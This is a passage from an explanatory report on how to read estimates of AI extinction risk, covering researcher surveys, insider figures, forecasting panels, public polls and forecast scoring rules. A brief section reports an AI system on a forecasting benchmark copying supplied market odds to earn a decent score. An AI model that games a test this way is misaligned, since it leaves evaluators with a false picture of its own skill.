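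The claim that researchers' estimate of the risk "doubled" between the last two surveys is true of the median on the general question, which rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts and then jump to 10%. Researchers in the sample probably became more worried, but not twice as worried.

### The people who did not answer

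Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, and that they may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

Non-response could change the result a lot. Suppose 15% of the people invited respond, which is not unusual for a survey of this size, and half of them put the risk at 10% or more. If only a quarter of the non-respondents would have done so, the true share among everyone invited would be 29%. If the non-respondents were more worried than the respondents, it would be above half. We can't tell from the response rate which group was more worried.

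AI Impacts offers several reasons to think that the people who did not respond were not very different from those who did. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents were paid, so people had reason to take part even if they were not interested in AI risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which suggests that sceptics did not quit at the questions about extinction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often than others and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, which would make the published figures too low.

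The survey's best evidence against response bias comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them. Campaigners for AI safety may well have been keener to reply, but they can't have produced the 5% median on their own.

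This does not prove that the absentees agree with the respondents. A researcher who has never thought about superintelligence but fills in a long questionnaire may think differently from an equally indifferent one who deletes the email. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people why they had declined, but only 12 replied. The median of 5% looks fairly robust, but a modest difference between respondents and absentees would change the "half of researchers" figure for the whole field. The problem was worse in the fourth survey, for which AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts looks for names.

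Reassuring statistics need the same scrutiny. In a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The other 97% may still worry about extinction, since someone can put its probability at 10% and still name deepfakes first. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The survey with the 3% result also had a response rate of 4%, by AI Impacts' account, so anyone who dismisses the alarming survey for its low response rate has to dismiss this one too.

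These researchers can tell us only a limited amount about the risk itself. Grace and colleagues warn that the predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", because the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. The answers about timing support this warning. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds of the same for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The surveys are good evidence that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, but poor evidence that the probability is 5%, 10% or 18%.

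### What famous insiders have actually claimed

Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are probably the people whose personal estimates non-specialists quote most. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has endorsed a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. He told the BBC that the figure "doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which suggests that he found it plausible rather than calculated it. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", with no date. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said at a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, also without giving a date.

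If you take 15% for Musk, the three estimates average about 17%, and it means nothing that this is close to the mean in the 2023 survey. Hinton was estimating the chance that everyone dies, while Amodei may have meant something much milder, and only Hinton gave a time period. Musk was also partly repeating Hinton, so the average counts Hinton's opinion nearly twice.

Forecasts are even harder to compare when some are conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates that appeared after Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams, thought such measures were as likely as not, and expected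 them to cut the risk to 10% would put the overall risk at 40%, lower than Irving's estimate.

A forecast's deadline can change even within a single article. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade" in the body text, but the bullet points at the top of the page give it as "this decade", which had little more than three years left in September 2026.

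Irving's estimate comes from a series of video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, conducted with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* relays Palisade's admission that the sample is not representative. The organisers approached people through their own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are heavily overrepresented. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls his own figure absurdly high. Another, Mary Phuong, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

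An insider may have seen unreleased systems or know how a company makes decisions, so the reasons behind their number are worth hearing. But the number is still one person's judgement, and twelve interviews can't show how many colleagues share it.

### Scenarios and panels

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI outgrows human control within a few years. Readers can easily mistake the year in its title for the year its authors expect everyone to die. Scenario writers pick dates so that they can describe events in detail. To learn how likely they think those events are, a reader has to find a separate forecast.

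Panels specify their forecasts more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives a 10% figure, which is the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. FRI defines catastrophe here as it did in the XPT. Because the report states the event, date and condition, anyone who shortens the forecast to "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" is responsible for leaving those details out.

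But organisers of panels can also misreport their own results. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, about AI. Its first report, in November 2025, described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days and weeks. FRI announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

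The question asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were not probabilities that the scenarios would occur, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

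An expert's probability of rapid progress can be very different from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". For example, she might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.1 × 80% plus 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%. Her answer would be almost the same as the published 23%, although she thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance.

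By 2 December FRI had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One report author had earlier defended the question in a reply to Bouchard, while noting that forum posts by FRI staff are not official positions. People will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid". Since no outside fact can settle the matter, FRI can use a vote of the panel to decide which answers were accurate and reward the people who gave them. This method, called intersubjective resolution, relies on the idea that a group's combined judgement is better than most individuals'. Ezra Karger of FRI also replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism did not greatly affect the results.

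This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but not of calling the answers probabilities. FRI could have asked for both expected votes and probabilities. The corrected sentence may not be quite right either, because one participating superforecaster later admitted he had misread the question. If others did the same, the 23% mixes expected votes with ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

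The mistake matters for forecasts of catastrophe because FRI's other forecast, a 10% chance of catastrophe, is conditional on rapid progress. The 23% is a predicted share of votes rather than the chance of rapid progress, so multiplying it by 10% to get 2.3% does not give the probability of catastrophe from rapid progress, or of any other event.

### How to trace a figure

Asking a chatbot for the true probability won't help much. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably repeat what people have written. Someone who has heard "10%" and checks it this way may get the same figure back without seeing most of the disagreement among people.

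| Who gave 10% | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, fourth AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None |
| Hinton, in NDTV | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade | None |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Median chatbot, Kauk | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None |

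Going back to the source is better and usually takes a few minutes. A good claim to check is NDTV's report that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years if the world does not add safeguards.

1. **Find the original wording.** The study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its participants rated 24 risks one by one, and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business went on as usual. Examples of such an outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. One very bad hurricane can cost that much, so this is nowhere near extinction.
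2. **See who was asked.** The organisers wanted international AI experts, which is a different group from conference authors, company staff or superforecasters.
3. **See who answered.** Here it was 272 people, over three rounds. A count of participants is not a response rate, and for that you also need the number of invitations.
4. **Look for the date of the answers, not of the article.** The experts gave theirs in late 2025, for the period up to 2030.
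5. **Compare the original with the version you heard.** NDTV kept the definition of catastrophe and the deadline, but it merged 18 risks, each at more than 10%, into a single chance of 10%. If the 18 were independent of one another and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They surely overlap, so the experts' combined figure would be lower than that, but it can't be as low as 10%.

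## What do polls about AI extinction measure?

Pollsters have been asking Americans since at least 2023 whether AI might end humanity, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll for the magazine The Argument in which only 27% of voters called extinction likely. In a later poll for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Two weeks after that, in September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Some people may have changed their minds over the summer, when Coxon's warning and several hacking incidents made the news, but the pollsters also asked about different things, namely how likely extinction was, how large the risk was, and whether people were concerned.

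### Concern, perceived risk and probability

Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction at 2%. One is very concerned, because a 2% chance of everyone dying is worse than any other danger she can think of. The other isn't especially concerned, because humanity will probably be fine and he can't do anything about it. Quinnipiac would count them in opposite groups even though their forecasts are the same.

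People's concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks this is unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it could happen. Many people agree with statements this cautious. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item, reports a YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That was three years before Coxon resigned, so Quinnipiac's combined 73% isn't clear evidence of a recent rise in fear.

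The polling company YouGov (2023) uses a stricter wording, with "will" instead of "could". It asks how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The answers are still ambiguous, because a respondent may be reporting how worried she is after considering how unlikely the outcome is, or how terrible she would find it if it happened.

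Perceived risk is closer to a forecast, but people also use "risk" to mean a mix of likelihood and severity. For the Politico poll, the research firm Public First had people choose between levels of risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. "Almost certain" sounds like a probability of about 95%. "Significant" and "moderate" have no agreed probability, so our two people at 2% could reasonably choose either, or a lower level.

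Probability is the only one of the three that anyone could later score against the outcome. The Argument came closer to measuring it by asking voters what was likely, but the 27% in its poll is a share of voters, not a 27% chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a similar confusion in its own report on expert forecasts.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
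|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Level of risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
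| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

Sampling error explains very little of these differences. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for Politico and 3.5 for Quinnipiac, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. These margins account for chance in who was sampled, but not for how the questions were worded.

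News reports blurred the distinctions further. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) described the 17% who chose Politico's top answer as Americans who "believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity", and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described the same poll as being about the "odds" of extinction. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented the results as a measure of terror. The majority in that headline includes the 26% who saw a moderate risk, but people see moderate risks in many things that don't terrify them, such as driving.

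### Harm, extinction and the missing deadline

Some polls that people cite on extinction are about much smaller harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. An AI agent that emptied a few bank accounts would arguably count. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This forecast is conditional, so someone who expects proper safeguards, and therefore no significant harm, could agree with it. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and the phrase "without proper safeguards" is leading.

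When Quinnipiac asked people who worry about AI which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments, but people who cite the figure usually mean a scenario in which an AI system escapes control.

None of the four questions in the table sets a deadline, at least as the pollsters or the press reported them. Respondents may therefore have different periods in mind, which can affect their answers. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% thought so about the next ten years.

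In the same survey, 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about extinction in general, before they saw any possible causes. That is slightly fewer than the 46% who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about extinction from AI alone. These answers would make no sense as probabilities, since AI is only one of the ways humanity could end. They are understandable as levels of concern, because people often worry more about what they can picture, and a named danger is easier to picture than extinction in general.

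### Five percent or one in 15 million

Asking for a number may not avoid these problems. The XPT's organisers asked for one in an accompanying survey of educated members of the public, and the results were surprising.

The question was about human extinction by 2100 from any cause, not just AI. When people answered in percent, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events beside the question, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first median is about 750,000 times the second.

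Asking for percentages may have raised the answers. Most people answer in whole numbers, so someone who thinks there is hardly any chance of extinction is likely to write 1%, which is a very high probability for an event that would kill everyone. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a paper on how people understand risk figures, suggests that frequencies, such as 5 people in every 100, may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

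But odds can mislead people too. According to the same paper, readers sometimes judge a "1 in x" figure by the size of x, and wrongly take 1 in 700 to be a higher chance than 1 in 500. That research is about people reading someone else's risk estimate, so it applies only indirectly to people stating their own. Still, a person who has trouble comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may not feel much difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 15 million.

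The examples could also have produced much of the drop. They give respondents a scale for very small chances, which most people lack. Respondents can also take them as a sign that the organisers expect a very small answer, and people with no firm opinion tend to follow such signs.

The format and the examples changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need four groups to test percentages and odds, each with and without examples. The examples would be responsible if the median fell sharply in both groups that saw them, and the format would be responsible if it fell sharply in both groups that used odds. The median might also fall sharply only in the group that used odds and saw examples, which would mean the drop required both.

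The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The examples may have corrected a tendency to give numbers that are far too large, or they may have led people to give numbers that are far too small. Quoting 1 in 15 million to show that the public isn't worried is therefore as poorly supported as quoting 5% to show that it is. Both figures also cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so neither is the public's p(doom).

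The public median in the XPT survey was a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. An American survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% for nearly the same event, although the most common answer was around 1%. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares used a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median before the talk was 40–60%, but the audience was self-selected and picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

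### Would experts have shifted too?

If a change of format can change the public's forecasts this much, it might also change those of experts and superforecasters. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, and superforecasters should be more fluent in probability than the public and less easily confused by a switch to odds.

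Both reasons are plausible, but they are predictions about what an experiment would find. Someone who has thought about extinction for years may still lack a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%. The employee also noted that researchers have done little work on forecasts of low probabilities, so even superforecasters may not be fluent with numbers that small. In the XPT, superforecasters' answers on AI extinction differed by many orders of magnitude, and some answered exactly zero.

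Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, their median was 5% with one version of the question and 10% with another. That shift is small compared with the public's, but both versions asked for a percentage, so the survey didn't test a change in answer format, which mattered most for the public.

This would be a problem even if experts were much less suggestible than the public. In the XPT, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a roughly eightfold difference. A tenfold effect on experts' answers would be far smaller than the effect in the public survey, but still larger than the difference between the two groups.

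### What people name without a prompt

A poll question about AI extinction may introduce the idea to people who have never considered it. To find out which threats people name unprompted, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The poll ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and people checked its work.

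Respondents most often named climate change (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). A quarter named an asteroid or another cosmic event. Only 9% named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters.

In 2023, YouGov gave British respondents a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three. About 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who later named it unprompted in the Rethink Priorities survey. YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three. That difference should have made YouGov's percentages lower, and they were lower for climate change and pandemics. The percentage for AI was higher, which suggests that seeing AI on the list led more people to choose it.

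Rethink Priorities offers two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and feel reassured that it is an acceptable answer when they see it on a list. If the second explanation is right, the 9% understates how many people had AI in mind.

The survey measures fairly well how readily people thought of AI as a cause of extinction in the summer of 2024, two years before Coxon's posts. It doesn't measure how likely the 9% thought extinction was. Some of the other 91% may also have seen AI as a danger, since each person could rank only three causes and anyone who would have put AI fourth wasn't counted. The 9% figure would probably be higher today, and repeating the same open question would be a good way to find out by how much.

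### People who change their answer

People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, even if it is carefully worded. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured how often this happens. In most of their surveys, people chose between two options, such as two invented candidates with different qualities, and faced the same choice again after a few other questions. Averaged over 53 surveys, 23% of people gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

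These people had learned nothing in the few moments between the two questions, and they don't seem to have noticed the repetition. In an earlier experiment with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it. When Jenke and King compared four questions from an American election survey with improved versions, the rate of changed answers rose slightly for two and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude that a good part of the inconsistency comes from randomness in people themselves, even when they have real opinions and the question is sound.

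Their surveys weren't about AI, so the rate for extinction questions could be higher or lower than 23%. Still, it would be surprising if people's answers about superintelligence were much steadier than their answers about political candidates.

A poll's percentage is more dependable than any single respondent's answer, because people who change their answers in opposite directions can cancel each other out. If 115 people in a thousand switch from yes to no and another 115 switch from no to yes, the percentage answering yes stays the same, although 23% of the sample changed its answer.

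The total can still be wrong when one side is much larger than the other. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer 13% of the time, so that about 23% of people would give different answers if asked twice. If 100 people in a thousand truly think extinction is likely, 87 of them will say so. But 117 of the other 900 will also say so by accident, and the poll will show 20% instead of 10%.

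On the same assumptions, a reported 27% would correspond to a true figure of about 19%, and a reported 73% to about 81%. Real slips are unlikely to be this regular, so these figures aren't corrections for the Argument or Quinnipiac polls, but they are a reason to be careful with any poll in which a small minority holds a striking view. The open question from Britain is less prone to this problem, because people rarely write "AI" in an empty box by accident.

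### Importance and change over time

Polls are much better at showing how an issue ranks against others. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. The poll also found that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely. Someone can care about extinction and still put the rent first, particularly if they think the danger is decades away or that voting won't affect it, so the poll's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". But the low ranking does suggest that few of them had a forecast they were ready to act on.

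Asking people how concerned they are about a single issue can make it look more important than it is. Fox News (2026) found in March that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI in general, but 86% were that concerned about inflation and 81% about healthcare. Concern about AI was level with concern about Iran getting a nuclear bomb.

Polls can also show change if the wording stays the same. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in April 2023, and 43% that November. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey of 1,110 adults with almost identical wording. The fall is too large to be sampling error. In 2025 YouGov reported that concern had risen again since March of that year. The 41% that YouGov found in 2026 isn't comparable, because that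 question was about whether "a technology" would end the human race, and some respondents will have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Repeating a question in the same words can also show that opinion has barely changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, despite the hacking incidents, Coxon's resignation and weeks of alarming headlines in between.

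The clearest change is a growing gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The political divide was smaller in the Politico poll and appeared only at some levels of risk. According to The Blaze, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters chose "almost certain", but 26% of Harris voters chose "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters.

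These facts are useful for predicting the politics of AI, but not for estimating the danger. An AI that killed everyone would kill liberals and conservatives alike, so the risk can't have risen for one group and stayed level for the other. At least some of the change in concern must have come from something else, such as party loyalty or the news each group follows.

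## How is a forecast scored once the outcome is known?

Once an event happens or its deadline passes, anyone can calculate how far a stated probability was from the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau.

The Brier score treats a forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for that forecast is the square of the difference, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brier counted "rain" and "no rain" separately and added the two squares, so his figures are twice as high as those in use today.

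Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. Each of those four adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the fifth adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 0.80, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who said 90% every time would add only 0.01 for each event that happened but 0.81 for the one that didn't, for a worse score of 0.17. Someone who said 70% every time would also score 0.17, and someone who called all five events certain would score 0.20.

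### Why it pays to be honest

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other answer gives them a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. She thinks she will score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so her expected score is

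p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p but states q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, which depends only on her belief. The second term is zero if she states her belief and positive otherwise. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the same term as the expected loss from misreporting. If she believes 80%, she expects to score 0.16 if she says 80%, 0.17 if she says 90% and 0.20 if she says 100%.

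Brier wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to say anything except what they expected. He wrote that under other schemes, forecasters often found it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather.

Simpler measures reward people for saying things they don't believe. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed the chance was 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 by saying 80% and 0.20 by saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate. Another simple method counts a forecast as right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50%. This score can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, so someone who said 51% gets as much credit as someone who said 99%.

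The proof assumes that the forecaster cares about her average score. A commentator who hopes to be the one person who saw a disaster coming may still exaggerate, because people remember a bold forecast that came true much better than several that didn't.

### What a confident miss costs

No single forecast can get a Brier score above 1, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes between degrees of extreme confidence. The logarithmic score has no upper limit. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces it to a 1952 proposal by Good. It is also strictly proper. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and a forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores one bit.

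| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.001% | 1.00 | 16.6 |
| 0% | 1.00 | Infinite |

If a disaster happens, the Brier score is nearly the same for someone who gave it a 1% chance and someone who gave it 0.001%, but the logarithmic score is far worse for the second person. If the disaster doesn't happen, the logarithmic score is likewise far worse for someone who was 99.999% sure of it than for someone who was 99% sure. Anyone who says 0% or 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later correct forecasts can't offset.

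Whether the logarithmic score is too harsh depends on what the forecasts are for. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares it with the Brier score for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. The Brier score penalizes an estimate that is too low as much, on average, as one that is too high by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty for erring low, at 0.1 in 1,000, is about five times the penalty for erring high, at 1.9 in 1,000. The paper suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. The logarithmic score seems the better choice for a danger that people might fail to prepare for.

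The two scores can also rank the same people differently. Lower is better on both. If 19 out of 20 events happen, someone who said 99.9% each time does better on the Brier score than someone who said 85% (0.050 versus 0.058), but worse on the logarithmic score (0.50 bits versus 0.36). *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends that evaluations always include the logarithmic score.

### Calibration and discrimination

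A forecaster needs two separate abilities to get a good Brier score. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The other is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A formula known as the Murphy decomposition, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

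In this passage only, "resolution" is a statistical term and does not mean the settling of a question. Calculating the three parts requires grouping the forecasts by stated probability.

- **Reliability** measures calibration. It is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** measures discrimination. It is the squared gap between the share of events that happened in a group and the share that happened overall, averaged in the same way. Higher is better.
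- **Uncertainty** is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions about AI, and 30 of the events happen. Ana gives every event a 30% chance. Ben gives 40 of the events a 60% chance and the other 60 a 10% chance. Of the 40 he rated likelier, 24 happen, as do 6 of the other 60. Cleo gives the same 40 events a 90% chance and the other 60 a 0% chance.

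| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| Cleo | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knew the base rate could have given her answers. Ben is equally well calibrated and can also distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Cleo distinguishes them exactly as well as Ben, but her numbers are so extreme that she loses most of her advantage over Ana. Her logarithmic score is infinitely bad because six events she had given a 0% chance happened. Anyone who knows her record can easily correct her forecasts by reading her 90% as 60% and her 0% as 10%.

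Brier found a similar pattern in 85 early rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when they put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones but were much too confident of rain, and Brier suggested they adjust their scale.

### Compared with what?

A Brier score is informative only when compared with another score on the same questions, either another forecaster's or that of a simple rule. If the events in question happen only 2% of the time, someone who says 2% to everything will get a near-perfect score of about 0.02 without knowing anything else. On questions that are close to even odds, a much worse score of 0.20 may take real skill.

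Weather forecasters usually compare themselves with the base rate. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times, so someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 in today's units. The actual forecaster scored 0.095. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the base-rate score. In Brier's example, this is 0.55. A forecaster who does no better than the base rate gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Ben's skill score is 0.29 and Cleo's is 0.09.

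Two other simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues", are often hard to beat when forecasting politics and technology. If a company has released a new model every four months for two years, a forecaster who expects another within six months has only followed the trend. Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. According to the summary in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, simple extrapolation typically did better than the experts, who predicted too much change.

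The right baseline for scoring a forecast depends on the subject. AI changes so fast that always predicting "no change" is an easy rule to beat, and an enthusiast who has beaten only that rule has shown little forecasting skill. On human extinction, people who have always predicted that humanity will survive have only matched the same rule.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by answering only easy questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of forecasting by AI systems and people, deals with this by requiring every AI system to answer all 1,000 questions in a set. If a system skips a question based on a data series, such as a share price, the test enters 50% for it. If it skips one from a prediction market or forecasting site, the test enters the crowd's forecast, so that nobody gains an advantage just by looking that forecast up.

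Some AI systems copy market forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the test's organisers, who gave GPT-4.5 the market forecasts and found that it submitted exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions. Copying produces a decent score because markets are fairly accurate, and a commentator who repeats the betting odds will have a good record for the same reason.

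Comparing forecasters who answered different questions is even harder. The superforecasters in ForecastBench answered theirs in mid-2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones since. The organisers adjust for the difficulty of each question, but Good Judgment objects, correctly, that the comparison is still partly extrapolated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

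### Skill or luck

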